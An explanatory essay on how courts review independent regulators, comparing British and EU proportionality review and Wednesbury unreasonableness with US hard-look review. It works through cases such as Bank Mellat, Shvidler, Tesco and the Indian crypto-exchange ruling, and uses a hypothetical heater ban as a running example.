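# Proportionality Review of Independent Regulators in European and Commonwealth Courts, Compared with US Hard-Look Review

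## What does a court check when someone challenges an independent regulator?

An independent regulator is a public body that applies the rules in a particular field, often makes them too, and takes no orders from ministers on individual cases. Many democracies have such regulators for energy, banking, medicines and broadcasting. A company or citizen who thinks a regulator has broken the law can usually take it to court. In judicial review, the court checks whether the regulator's decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one available.

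Courts in Germany and the European Union, and in some cases courts in Britain and the Commonwealth, ask whether a regulator's measure is proportionate to its aim. US federal courts apply hard-look review, which asks whether the agency examined the evidence and explained its choice. The difference would matter a good deal for an AGI authority, a still hypothetical body with power to license, halt or run the development of AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most work.

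### Why the job falls to courts

Britain has around 90 regulators, according to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024). Stuart Hudson, a former official at two of them, told the committee that it is unusual for a democracy to put decisions beyond direct political control, and that governments had normally done so to keep policy stable over the long term and to stop industry from lobbying ministers. A firm that needs thirty years to earn back the cost of a power station will build more readily if the next election cannot change the pricing rules. The other common argument is expertise, since a minister who changes post every two years will not learn much about reactor safety or bank capital. *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet) describes how such bodies spread across Western Europe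 over half a century, in utilities, telecoms, competition and media.

Independence makes regulators less accountable. Voters "can't vote out bad regulators", as one of the committee's witnesses put it. Ministers keep some influence because they appoint the boards, fund some of the regulators and send many of them letters about the government's priorities. Parliament can summon the people in charge, but the committee found Parliament's scrutiny reactive and piecemeal. Courts provide a useful check because they cannot ignore a properly brought case, even if the subject is dull or no longer in the news.

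Judicial review is still an odd cure for regulators' lack of democratic legitimacy, because it has one unelected body correct another. Majone (1998) counted both courts and agencies among the independent institutions to which the modern regulatory state hands power, and saw a problem of democratic legitimacy in the whole arrangement. Much of the law on this subject comes from judges worried about intervening too little or too much.

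Regulators in the United States have become less independent. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the US Supreme Court held that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection, from dismissal by the president. The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve, the central bank, is a special case. Agencies like the FTC therefore no longer fit the definition of an independent regulator very well. Courts still apply hard-look review to them, because it never depended on their independence.

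### Power, procedure, facts and substance

Suppose a product-safety regulator bans a small gas heater popular with campers. Twelve people have died of carbon monoxide poisoning in five years, all in tents or closed rooms. The manufacturer sues, arguing that a large warning label would have been enough. The court might look at four things.

Courts check, among other things, whether the regulator had the legal power to act, such as whether the statute allows it to ban products or only to set safety standards for them. Judges often decide this for themselves, since interpreting statutes is their job, but a vague statute gives them less to base a decision on. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee complained that many regulators have accumulated duties that are not ranked. The energy and water regulators, for instance, must weigh customers' bills against investment. If the law does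 not say which comes first, a regulator that favours either one is unlikely to have broken it.

The court also checks procedure, including whether the regulator warned the manufacturer and listened to its side. This can decide a case without any discussion of heaters. In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court set aside a Treasury order that cut an Iranian bank off from Britain's financial markets. One of its two grounds, by six votes to three, was that the Treasury had given the bank no notice and no chance to respond. The Treasury is a ministry, but regulators also owe a duty of fairness.

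English courts mostly avoid deciding disputed facts. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Admin Court Judicial Review Guide* says that in most cases a dispute about primary facts was for the decision-maker to resolve. Evidence is nearly always written, and judges allow cross-examination only exceptionally. A manufacturer who says that three of the twelve deaths had some other cause will therefore struggle to win on that point. This restraint is sensible, because a court that never hears the toxicologists is badly placed to overrule them. But it also means that a regulator can successfully defend a decision based on bad facts if its paperwork is in order.

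Last, the court checks whether a ban was an acceptable response to the facts, assuming the regulator had the power to impose it and gave a fair hearing. The legal systems differ most on this question.

All of this concerns judicial review, which is different from a merits appeal. In a merits appeal, the losing party uses a right granted by the legislature to go to a court or specialist tribunal that may decide the matter afresh and replace the regulator's decision with its own. The tribunal could hear the toxicologists, conclude that a label is enough, and order a label. It could not do this on judicial review, even if it thought the ban was foolish.

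Whether a company gets a merits appeal or judicial review depends on the regulator's own statute. Judicial review in England is a last resort, as Chambers and Partners' *Public & Administrative Law & Judicial Review 2026* (2026) explains, and a claimant generally has to use any statutory appeal first. Some statutory appeals are not merits appeals, because the statute requires the tribunal to apply the standards of judicial review. Anyone designing a new regulator should probably decide which kind of review to provide before debating doctrine.

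### Three tests and one heater

Wednesbury unreasonableness is the easiest of the tests for a regulator to pass. It comes from the Court of Appeal's *Associated Provincial Picture Houses, Limited v Wednesbury Corporation* (1948), a case about an English town council's restrictions on Sunday cinema. Under this test, a court may strike down a decision "so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could ever have come to it". Lord Greene, who gave the leading judgment, added that proving this would take something overwhelming. The court also checks that the authority considered the matters the law required and ignored irrelevant ones.

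The court asks whether any reasonable regulator could ban a heater that had killed twelve people. One obviously could, so the manufacturer loses, and the court never has to compare the ban with the label. The cinema's owners had lost in the same way. The council had barred all children under fifteen, and the owners argued that it should have barred only those who came without an adult. The Court of Appeal declined to weigh one rule against the other.

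Hard-look review sets a higher standard for the regulator's reasoning. A US court sets aside agency action if the agency ignored important matters or failed to explain its choice. American lawyers trace this standard mainly to *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case on car safety. For the heater, the court would read the file to see whether the regulator considered the label, an obvious alternative that the manufacturer raised. If the decision does not discuss labels, the ban is at serious risk of being set aside. If the regulator wrote three pages on why campers ignore labels, with figures from an earlier product, the ban probably survives, even if the judges would have chosen the label themselves.

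The proportionality test goes to the result. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler*, a blog commentary on a 2025 sanctions case, gives the four steps as British judges now state them. In plain words:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify interfering with a fundamental right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have achieved the aim without compromising it?
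4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the interests of the community?

A measure has to pass all four parts of the proportionality test. British courts apply the test mainly where a right under the European Convention on Human Rights is at stake, as the legal publisher LexisNexis notes, or where a statute requires it. The manufacturer would argue that the ban interferes with its property.

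Saving lives is an important aim and a ban serves it, so the ban easily passes the first two steps. It may well pass the third too, even though a label is milder. Suppose the evidence shows that a label would prevent eight of every twelve deaths. The ban passes because the label would give up a third of the aim. If a cheap sensor that cuts off the gas would have prevented all twelve, the ban fails.

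A lot depends on how the aim is described. Only the ban or the sensor can achieve "no deaths from this heater", but the label might fully achieve "make this heater as safe as other heaters". Regulators usually write their own aims, and a well-advised regulator will write one that only its preferred measure can satisfy. A court that accepts that aim without question leaves itself little to check at step three.

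The remaining step is the fair balance, where the court weighs four deaths every five years against the manufacturer's business and the interests of campers who use the heater safely. Further evidence about carbon monoxide will not settle this. This step also separates proportionality from the other two tests, because the court may find that a regulator went too far even if the regulator considered everything relevant and reached a decision that nobody could call irrational. The majority in the sanctions case made this point in a passage that Public Law for Everyone reproduces.

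British judges say that proportionality review is not a merits appeal, because the authority still chooses what to do and the court rules only on whether that choice was lawful. They are right that a court that finds the ban disproportionate cannot design the label. But the court has still formed its own view on whether the ban's benefits justified its burdens, which is most of what the regulator was there to decide.

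### How hard the court looks

How strictly a court reviews a regulator's decision depends only partly on whether it applies proportionality, which sounds like the stricter test, or Wednesbury. Mathews (2020), in *Reasonableness and Proportionality*, notes that people sometimes place the two at opposite ends of the spectrum of scrutiny. But the intensity of review, meaning how closely the court examines the decision, can vary under the same test. It depends largely on deference, the weight the court gives to the regulator's own judgment because of its expertise or democratic mandate.

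In *Bank Mellat*, nine judges applied the same proportionality test to the same facts and split five to four. Lord Sumption, for the majority, described the task as "an exacting analysis of the factual evidence", a phrase highlighted in the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013). The majority found that the bank posed no greater risk than comparable banks and that the Treasury had singled it out arbitrarily. The four dissenters gave the Treasury a wide margin and found the order proportionate. In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), the majority of the UK Supreme Court also gave ministers a wide margin and upheld the sanctions.

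In the heater example, the manufacturer can do better under a reasonableness test, supposedly the weaker one, if the court examines the evidence more carefully. Suppose one court applies proportionality but accepts the regulator's claims that no label could work and that the balance is fair. It asks all four questions but upholds the ban without testing any of the regulator's answers. Another court applies only a reasonableness test but reads the incident reports closely. It notices that eleven of the twelve heaters came from a single batch with a faulty valve, and holds that no reasonable regulator could ban the whole product on that evidence.

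The majority in the sanctions case said that whether a court should defer depends on the importance of the right, the degree of interference with it, and how well placed the court is to judge, given the expertise and democratic accountability of each side. Expertise and accountability tend to point the same way for a minister, but not for an independent regulator. The regulator's expertise is a good reason to trust it on whether labels work. It helps much less on the fair balance, because a toxicologist knows no better than a judge how much campers' convenience should count against four lives. Public Law for Everyone argues that deference at this step makes sense on grounds of democracy rather than competence, and a regulator outside ministers' control has little democratic standing.

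The regulator can reasonably answer that Parliament chose to give it the decision. Lord Greene gave a version of this answer in *Wednesbury*, but he was talking about an elected borough council. This suggests that courts should trust independent regulators at least as much as ministers on technical questions, but rather less on the final balance.

### What happens to the decision

If the regulator wins, the court upholds the ban. If it loses, the court will usually quash the ban, which takes away its legal force. Remedies in England are discretionary, so the court does not have to quash the ban, and LexisNexis' *Judicial review process* notes that it can delay the effect of a quashing order. A delay could matter here because, without one, a paperwork mistake might put the heaters back on sale immediately.

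A court may also remand the decision, which means sending it back to the regulator to make or explain again. US courts usually do this when an agency loses under hard-look review, and they sometimes leave the rule in force while the agency redoes the work. Judges replace the regulator's decision with their own mainly in merits appeals.

The reason the manufacturer won can matter more to it than the court's order. If the regulator lost because it held no hearing or never discussed labels, it can hold the hearing, add the missing discussion and issue the same ban again. But if the court found the ban disproportionate, the regulator needs new evidence or a milder measure.

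## How closely do British courts examine regulators?

British judges have argued for about forty years, without settling the question, over whether every public decision should have to be proportionate. The standard of review therefore varies. If a company can rely on a Convention right or a statute that requires proportionality, the court applies the four-step proportionality test. In most other cases it applies the Wednesbury test, which judges now use more strictly than its wording suggests. Parliament can also set the standard for a particular regulator by statute, and companies lobby hard over which one it chooses.

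### A cinema, a spy agency and the armed forces

The council won *Wednesbury* easily. The statute let it attach any conditions it thought fit to a Sunday licence, and gave cinemas no right of appeal. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Greene reasoned that there was "an end of the case" once the cinema's barrister accepted that the council could consider children's welfare. If the court went on to ask whether the condition was sensible, it would be taking over a job that Parliament had given the council because of its "knowledge and experience".

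Courts usually justify deference by pointing to expertise, but in *Wednesbury*, the case that gave English law its most deferential test, the judges assumed the council had expertise without checking. Carnwath (2014), in *From Rationality to Proportionality in the Modern Law*, a lecture he gave as a UK Supreme Court justice, found no mention in the judgment of any evidence from the council. The judges did not ask what the council knew about bringing up children, or why it was bad for a fourteen-year-old to see a film with their parents, and they did not need to hear from the council's barrister before deciding the case.

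The test looked even harder to meet after *Council of Civil Service Unions v Minister for the Civil Service* (1985), known as the GCHQ case. In December 1983 the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, instructed that staff at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, could no longer belong to national trade unions. The unions argued that the government should have consulted them, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against them on grounds of national security. The judges still expected the government to produce evidence that consulting first would have provoked disruption.

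Lord Diplock used the case to sort the grounds of judicial review into illegality, procedural impropriety and irrationality, and said that proportionality might one day be added. He called a decision irrational if its "defiance of logic or of accepted moral standards" was so outrageous that nobody sensible could have made it. Carnwath thought this made very little sense, since judges are supposed to be dispassionate and outrage is an emotion. Paul Craig, a leading administrative law scholar, struggled to think of a real case bad enough to qualify.

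In practice claimants won fairly often. Andrew Le Sueur, another law professor, examined 41 challenges for unreasonableness that English courts decided between January 2000 and July 2003, and Carnwath reports that 18 of them succeeded. In one, the government had compensated fur farmers for their breeding females but not their breeding males, and the judge observed that breeding requires both. Claimants need the court's permission to bring a judicial review, which filters out many hopeless claims, so the success rate is probably inflated, but it is still far too high for a test that only outrageous decisions are supposed to fail.

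*R v Ministry of Defence, ex parte Smith* (1996) showed the limits of the reasonableness test. The claimants challenged the armed forces' policy of discharging all gay people. By then, the courts were demanding more justification for a decision the more it interfered with human rights, and Sir Thomas Bingham explicitly adopted that approach in the Court of Appeal. He still could not find the policy unreasonable, and the claimants lost.

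They then went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which enforces the Convention. In *Smith and Grady v United Kingdom* (1999), that court found that the government's case for the ban rested solely on the hostility of heterosexual personnel, which could no more justify it than racial hostility could justify excluding people by race. The court also held that the English test set the threshold so high that it effectively stopped English courts from considering proportionality at all, as Singh (2026), a Court of Appeal judge, recounts in the lecture *Substantive Principles of Administrative Law*. The case is the best evidence that the choice of test can change the result, because both courts examined the same policy and Bingham had used the most demanding version of Wednesbury available.

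### Proportionality arrives with the Human Rights Act

The Human Rights Act 1998, in force from October 2000, makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with a Convention right. Regulators are public authorities, so the Act binds them as well as ministers.

The House of Lords formally recognised proportionality the next year, in *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Daly* (2001). Prison policy kept all prisoners out of their cells during searches, even while officers examined letters to and from their lawyers. The judges accepted that the prison service might need to exclude a prisoner who disrupted searches, but saw no need to exclude everyone else. Lord Steyn said that most cases would have the same result under either test, and gave *Smith* as an example of an exception.

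*Daly* contained only three of the four steps. According to *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality* (Reed, 2026), a lecture by the president of the Supreme Court, the fourth step, fair balance, was not clearly part of the British test until *Bank Mellat* in 2013. Reed had taken the four-part version from Canadian law. His reason for adding the last step, which came from a Canadian chief justice, was that importance, rational connection and less intrusive means all start from the measure's purpose, so a court could apply them without ever asking how badly the measure hurts anyone.

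The majority in *Bank Mellat* found against the Treasury without needing special knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme. Ministers had told Parliament that the bank's internal procedures were a particular problem, but in court they argued instead that any Iranian bank might end up channelling money to the programme. Yet the government had left comparable banks in the London market, subject only to ordinary sanctions and risk warnings. Lord Sumption asked why those measures would not be enough for Bank Mellat too, and the government could not explain. Claimants can use the same method against a regulator, because a judge needs no knowledge of bank capital to notice that the regulator gave a similar bank only a warning.

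### Kennedy, Pham and Keyu

Judges then began to say that the common law, the part of English law that judges develop case by case, was moving in the same direction without the Human Rights Act. In *Kennedy v Charity Commission* (2014), a journalist had asked the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, for documents about three of its inquiries. The Commission refused, and he lost in the Supreme Court, partly because the majority thought he should have relied on the Commission's duties under charity law instead of freedom of information law.

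The journalist had objected that a court would examine a refusal too loosely under the common law. Lord Mance replied that the scrutiny would not differ significantly from proportionality review under the Convention. He said that the common law no longer applied a single rigid test of irrationality to every case, and that both kinds of review involve weight and balance. In his view, the advantage of proportionality was that it gives structure to the exercise. These remarks are encouraging for claimants, but they described how a court would treat a claim that the journalist had not brought.

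*Pham v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015) concerned a man born in Vietnam whom the home secretary had stripped of British citizenship on suspicion of terrorism. The main issue was whether this made him stateless, and the Supreme Court held that it did not. Several justices also discussed the test for removing a status as important as citizenship. Lord Reed drew on *Daly* and similar cases to suggest that courts may read a statute authorising serious interference with important legal rights as permitting no more than is necessary. He called this "in substance, a requirement of proportionality".

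Later that year, in *R (Keyu) v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2015), the claimants asked the Supreme Court to replace Wednesbury entirely with proportionality. They were relatives of 24 unarmed villagers whom British soldiers had killed in Malaya in 1948, and they wanted a public inquiry. The five justices declined to decide the point. They said that a change with such large constitutional implications would need a panel of nine, and that there was no reason to convene one because the claim would fail under proportionality too. Singh, speaking in March 2026, still treated the question as open.

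For now, claims based on a Convention right remain the main route to proportionality review. Both companies and individuals can bring these claims, because the Convention protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person".

A public body that has created a clear expectation about how it will act, or has published a policy, also generally has to show that departing from it is proportionate. Singh points out that this rule developed outside both human rights and European law. It could matter a good deal to regulators because they constantly publish guidance. For example, a regulator that promised heater makers two years' notice of new standards and then imposed them overnight would have to justify breaking its promise as well as the standards themselves.

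While Britain was a member of the EU, proportionality also bound British regulators whenever they acted within the scope of EU law, which included much of telecoms and finance. The Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023 removed the general principles of EU law, including proportionality, from domestic law at the end of that year. In EU-derived law, proportionality still applies where the text of a regulation that Britain kept requires it.

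In most other cases, British courts apply the Wednesbury unreasonableness test. A consumer group that thinks the energy regulator has set a price cap too high usually has no property at stake, so it has to argue that the cap is unreasonable or find an error of law or procedure. An energy company that thinks the same cap is too low has a much better chance of getting the court to consider proportionality.

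### The Russian sanctions cases

The fullest recent statement of the proportionality test is in the sanctions judgment of July 2025, which dealt with two appeals. Eugene Shvidler, a wealthy British businessman, brought one of them. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, the foreign secretary froze his assets worldwide. The government relied on his association with Roman Abramovich, a Russian billionaire already under sanctions, and on his former seat on the board of Evraz, a mining company with operations in Russia. The other claimant, Dalston Projects, owned a yacht that the transport secretary had detained in London's docks. The yacht's ultimate owner, Sergei Naumenko, was a rich Russian living in Russia with no known political role.

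Lord Sales and Lady Rose, writing for a majority of four in the UK Supreme Court, said that a court must decide for itself whether a measure is proportionate. The High Court judge in Shvidler's case was wrong to ask only whether the minister could properly have concluded that the measure was proportionate. A minister who never thought about the claimant's rights does not lose for that reason alone, because the court must decide whether the measure actually violated them.

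The majority thought a court could assess the effect on the claimants and their families as well as a minister could. But ministers had better information about whether sanctions might influence Russia, and they were accountable to the public for foreign policy. The majority therefore gave them a "wide margin of appreciation", meaning considerable latitude, at all four steps, although at the fair balance step this applied only to the public interest side.

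Given that margin, the government had to show very little about the sanctions' results. Nobody could know whether freezing one man's assets would affect the war, so the majority considered the combined effect of all the sanctions and asked whether each measure made some plausible contribution. The yacht's charter income would probably have reached the Russian economy, and losing it might turn a member of the elite against the war. Sanctions on Shvidler might deter others from joining such companies, and might lead him to pressure Abramovich.

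The court considered less intrusive means in a single paragraph, because the claimants' lawyers could not suggest any that would work. This was almost inevitable once the government had defined its aim as putting pressure on Russia through rich individuals, since any milder measure would have applied less pressure.

In assessing the fair balance, the majority accepted that the effects on Shvidler were "very drastic". His children had lost their places at English private schools. But he could apply for licences to spend money on basic needs, and sanctions must cause hardship to be effective. All five justices upheld the yacht's detention, and four of them upheld the freeze.

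In an ordinary judicial review, a public body generally cannot defend its decision with reasons it thought of afterwards. Under proportionality it can, because the court looks at all the evidence available at the hearing, but judges may give those reasons less weight if the body did not consider them when it decided. The sanctions ministers' later reasons were not discounted in this way, because the ministers had kept the measures under review throughout. A regulator that bans a heater and never reviews the ban would be in a weaker position.

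### Lord Leggatt's objection to "fair balance"

Lord Leggatt would have freed Shvidler's assets. He noted that Shvidler had left the Soviet Union as a stateless refugee, had never been a citizen of the Russian Federation and had not visited it since 2007. Nobody accused Shvidler of breaking any law. Lord Leggatt thought the government had failed at the second step because it had not shown a rational connection between the freeze and the war.

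He examined the evidence, which came from a Foreign Office official, and found "no more than armchair theories". The official said the freeze would encourage Abramovich both to lobby President Putin and to distance himself from him. The official also said it would encourage Shvidler to sell his shares in Evraz, but a freeze prevents him from selling anything. It was also supposed to warn directors to leave such companies, but Shvidler and nine of the other ten Evraz directors had already resigned. And the government had apparently taken no action against the directors of BP, although BP had a large joint venture with Russia's state oil company.

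The majority answered some of these points. They thought Abramovich might do for a friend what he would not do for himself, so adding Shvidler to the list could still influence him. They also said that leaving some businessmen off the list did not mean the government thought milder measures would be enough, which had been the flaw in *Bank Mellat*. They did not really address the contradictions in the official's account. Lord Leggatt seems to have the stronger argument about the evidence, at least if the court is supposed to make its own assessment.

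His more theoretical complaint was about the fourth step, "fair balance". He argued that a benefit to the community and a wrong to one person can't be weighed against each other because they have no common unit. In his view, weighing them anyway defeats the purpose of rights, which is to limit what the community may do to individuals for its own benefit. If the two were weighed, a large enough benefit could justify almost any wrong. He would instead ask whether the interference is just, given its effect on the person and the strength of the reasons for it.

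He also thought judges should not defer to ministers on this question. The minister is a party to the case and under political pressure to put the collective interest first. Courts are impartial and used to testing arguments in public.

Mark Elliott, a law professor at Cambridge, criticised both sides on his blog, Public Law for Everyone. He disliked the majority's phrase "margin of appreciation". Strasbourg judges use it because they sit at a distance from 46 different societies, which a British court does not. The phrase also suggests that judges may not review some decisions, whereas the majority had described judges giving weight to the minister's view while reaching their own.

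Elliott thought Lord Leggatt had attacked a position that the majority did not hold, because they had decided the question themselves and had not treated the balance as a calculation of money or utility. Elliott doubted that asking whether an interference is "just" would make much difference in practice, but he welcomed the dissent because he thought the court had become too uniform on such questions.

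Lord Leggatt's argument applies only partly to regulators. Like a minister, a regulator is a party to the case and exists to pursue a collective interest. But it faces less political pressure, and he was willing to give more weight to officials' judgments where they drew on real evidence or experience. A medicines regulator with ten years of data on side effects could satisfy him more easily than a foreign ministry speculating about opinion in Moscow.

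The judgment left some confusion about appeals. The Supreme Court said that an appeal court should sometimes assess proportionality afresh and sometimes only check the first judge's work, depending on factors such as how important the issue is to society. A law firm's commentary on Mondaq, *Supreme Court decides on the correct standard of review for proportionality*, concluded that this leaves appeal courts significant discretion. Elliott noted that the justices suggested a court in doubt should try both methods, but did not say what it should do if they give different answers. A regulator that wins in the High Court may therefore not know how secure its win is.

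Later rulings have not changed the test. In *R v ABJ* (2026), the Supreme Court held that criminalising expressions of support for a banned organisation is proportionate. Administrative Court Blog's *Proportionality by the back door?* (2026) noted that the justices also invited trial judges to be "robust" in stopping weak prosecutions, which allows some proportionality review in individual cases. In September, New Law Journal's *Public law update* (2026), written by lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still found the appropriate standard of review uncertain.

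### What happens when the defendant is a regulator

*R (Lumsdon) v Legal Services Board* (2015) is the leading Supreme Court decision on proportionality review of an independent regulator. The board oversees the bodies that regulate lawyers in England and Wales. It had approved a scheme to grade barristers and solicitors who appear in criminal courts, based on judges' assessments of them during trials. Barristers challenged the scheme under regulations that implemented an EU directive on services. The regulations allowed such a scheme only if no less restrictive measure would achieve its aim.

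Lord Reed and Lord Toulson explained that EU proportionality differs somewhat from the Convention version. Under EU law, a measure must be suitable and necessary, and judges often weigh its benefits against its burdens as part of necessity rather than as a separate step. EU judges overturn the EU's own policy choices only if they are manifestly inappropriate, but they review a national body more strictly when it restricts a basic freedom of the single market. The Supreme Court therefore had to decide for itself whether the scheme was proportionate.

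The barristers still lost. The justices accepted that incompetent advocates can do serious harm and that the board could choose a high level of protection for the public. Although they did not apply the most lenient test, they gave weight to the board's judgment that a lighter scheme would not protect people as well, because its expertise was relevant to that question.

In *Tesco v Competition Commission* (2009), the regulator lost. The Competition Commission had investigated supermarkets, found that some towns had too little choice, and recommended that planning authorities apply a "competition test", which would stop a chain that already dominated an area from opening more large stores there. Tesco challenged the recommendation in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist body whose panels combine lawyers with people who know economics or business. The statute required the tribunal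 to apply the principles of judicial review.

The tribunal accepted that the Commission had wide discretion over remedies, but the Commission had to consider whether its remedy was proportionate. The tribunal said that the more intrusive or uncertain a remedy is, the more deeply the regulator may need to investigate it. The Commission had not properly examined the costs of its test, in particular the loss to shoppers if the test blocked a store they wanted and no competitor built one instead. The tribunal quashed the recommendation and sent it back. Later that year the Commission supplied the missing analysis and made the same recommendation.

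*Tesco* is perhaps the most useful of these cases for anyone designing a regulator. It was formally a judicial review, and the tribunal did not decide whether the competition test was a good idea. But the tribunal understood economics and read the file closely enough to find what was missing. Many ordinary courts applying proportionality would have examined it less carefully.

Where proportionality doesn't apply, a complaint of unequal treatment like the one that won *Bank Mellat* can fail. In *R (Gallaher) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018), the Office of Fair Trading had fined several companies over tobacco prices. It had mistakenly assured one company that it would benefit if others appealed successfully. When others did, the Office repaid that company. Two more companies asked for the same treatment, but the Supreme Court ruled against them because the regulator had a rational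 reason not to repeat its mistake at public expense. Singh notes that lawyers usually take the case to mean that equal treatment is only one aspect of rationality, not a separate rule that courts enforce. Regulators can therefore treat similar companies differently if they have a sensible explanation.

### When Parliament chooses the standard

Section 195 of the Communications Act 2003 used to require the Competition Appeal Tribunal to decide telecoms companies' appeals against Ofcom, the communications regulator, on the merits, by reference to the grounds that the company put forward. Large operators appealed often, and ministers came to think that this made regulation slow and expensive. The operators replied that Ofcom's decisions moved enormous sums of money and that someone should check whether those decisions were right.

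Ministers secured the change they wanted in section 87 of the Digital Economy Act 2017, which inserted a new section 194A requiring the tribunal to apply the same principles as a court would on judicial review. At first this changed less than it appeared to, because EU law required appeals in which "the merits of the case are duly taken into account", and the Court of Appeal had said in a 2008 case brought by T-Mobile that judicial review was flexible enough to achieve this. Since Brexit, the EU requirement no longer supports that standard, so the closeness of review depends more on the tribunal itself.

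Energy companies have an intermediate form of review. They can appeal to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on the ground that a decision by the energy regulator was "wrong" in one of several ways listed in the statute. Wales & West Utilities, a gas network, argued in the High Court that the CMA should have formed its own view of how much weight the regulator should give its various duties. According to a report on Mondaq, the CMA should not fully rehear the case or remake the decision, so its review is narrower than the word "wrong" suggests.

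The largest recent dispute was over the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets the CMA designate very powerful technology companies and impose rules on how they behave. The government's original bill provided for judicial review of all the CMA's decisions under the new regime. Large technology companies wanted merits appeals, while smaller rivals and news publishers feared that such appeals would delay every decision for years.

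In November 2023 the government partly met the large companies' demands by amending the bill to allow merits appeals against fines and to require that the rules be proportionate. The House of Lords, Parliament's upper house, voted to reverse both changes. The Commons restored them, and the Lords gave way shortly before the Act passed in May 2024.

Under section 103, the tribunal reviews most of the CMA's decisions about designated companies on judicial review principles, but section 19 lets the CMA impose a conduct requirement only if "it considers" that doing so would be proportionate to aims such as fair dealing and open choices. The CMA can argue from the words "it considers" that the tribunal should ask only whether the CMA's view was reasonable. A company will cite *Tesco* and argue that the CMA must show the evidence and reasoning behind its view. If the tribunal follows *Tesco*, it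 will check the evidence fairly thoroughly but will not decide again whether the requirement was wise.

Supporters of judicial review were probably right to worry more about delay than about the legal test. In a merits appeal, the parties can bring new evidence and opposing economists, which takes time whoever wins. A company that profits from the existing arrangement benefits from each month that a new rule is on hold.

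### Should proportionality replace Wednesbury?

The modern campaign to replace the Wednesbury test began with a 1987 article by Jeffrey Jowell and Anthony Lester. In Singh's summary, they argued that the test does not explain why a decision is unreasonable, and that it falsely implies courts step in only when an official has gone mad. They also argued that it is circular, like a law that permits the demolition of unfit houses and defines an unfit house as one that no fit house could resemble.

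They also answered the usual worry about judicial power by arguing that a vague test lets judges hide their own social and economic preferences, and that stated principles would make this harder. Craig has long argued for proportionality as a general ground of review, partly because judges already weigh competing considerations under the name of reasonableness and might as well do so openly. In *Daly*, Lord Cooke called *Wednesbury* a retrogressive decision. By 2014, Carnwath thought there was "little to choose" between reasonableness and proportionality, and that the *Wednesbury* decision itself would be hard to justify under modern law.

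Opponents of extending proportionality beyond human rights cases mostly accept it within them. Michael Taggart, a New Zealand scholar, argued in 2008 that courts should use proportionality for rights and reasonableness for other public wrongs. Jason Varuhas has argued that the two bodies of law serve different purposes. In his view, rights law protects individuals, so the state should have to justify itself to them. Ordinary judicial review keeps public bodies within their powers and properly run, and a test built around interference with a right suits it poorly.

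Philip Sales made a related argument in 2013, before he joined the Supreme Court and co-wrote the sanctions judgment. He argued that rationality review respects Parliament's decision to give a choice to someone other than the judges, and that general proportionality review would erode that respect. Even Jowell later subtitled a chapter on the two tests "Neither Merger nor Takeover".

The opponents' argument is strongest for decisions like price controls. Suppose a water regulator has to choose between lower bills now and fewer burst pipes in twenty years. There is no individual right to weigh, and a judge applying "fair balance" would simply be redoing the regulator's main task. The middle steps of the proportionality test are easier to defend here. A court does no harm by asking a regulator whether its measure will work and whether it considered a cheaper one, and *Tesco* suggests that a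 good tribunal will ask anyway.

A change of test may also matter less than people expect. Singh ends his lecture with *Short v Poole Corporation* (1926), in which the court upheld as reasonable a council's policy of dismissing women teachers when they married. Lawyers remember the case for a judge's remark that dismissing a teacher for having red hair would be unreasonable. Singh finds it hard to believe that a judge today would uphold the council's policy, or the ban in *Smith*, even under ordinary principles of public law. Ideas of what is reasonable have changed under a test of the same name, but not soon enough to help the servicemen and women in *Smith*, who won three years after the ban was upheld, in a court that applied proportionality.

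## What have other Commonwealth courts done with proportionality?

The four-step test that Lord Reed brought into British law comes from *R v Oakes* (1986), a Canadian criminal case about a statute that presumed anyone caught with drugs meant to sell them. In *Bank Mellat* he traced proportionality from German administrative law to the European courts, from Strasbourg to Canada, and from Canada to other common law countries. Courts in those countries widely use it to judge whether a statute violates the constitution, but they agree much less about applying it to a regulator's decisions.

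### India's central bank and the crypto exchanges

In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank and banking regulator, issued a circular telling banks to stop serving anyone who dealt in virtual currencies such as bitcoin and giving them three months to end existing relationships. Trading stayed legal, but the exchanges where people swapped rupees for bitcoin could hardly survive without bank accounts. Exchange companies, their shareholders and an industry association sued. In *Internet and Mobile Association of India v. Reserve Bank of India* (2020), three judges of the Supreme Court set the circular aside.

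The judges first rejected most of the exchanges' arguments. The statute let the RBI give banks directions in the public interest, and Justice Ramasubramanian, who wrote the judgment, held that the public included people who buy virtual currencies. The RBI could act before any harm occurred, and it did not matter that the exchanges were outside its remit. The exchanges suggested that the RBI could have cut off only the fully anonymous currencies, but the judges left that question to experts.

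The exchanges also argued that a statutory body deserved less deference than Parliament or ministers. Ramasubramanian disagreed, noting that the RBI was "created with a mandate to get liberated even from its creator" and that only it could issue bank notes. The Indian judges treated independence as a reason for more deference, whereas British judges look partly to democratic accountability. That makes sense for interest rates, where independence is meant to keep politicians out, but it is a weaker reason to trust the RBI on whether a legal business may have a bank account.

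The exchanges won under Article 19(1)(g) of the Indian constitution, which protects citizens' freedom to carry on a trade or business. Companies are not citizens, but some of the exchanges' shareholders were, and those shareholders had joined the case. People who bought bitcoin as a hobby had no trade to protect, and professional traders could still swap one virtual currency for another. Only the exchanges had suffered a "deadly blow". Because a business without banking soon closes, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) had a heavy burden to justify its action, and the judges applied the four-step test.

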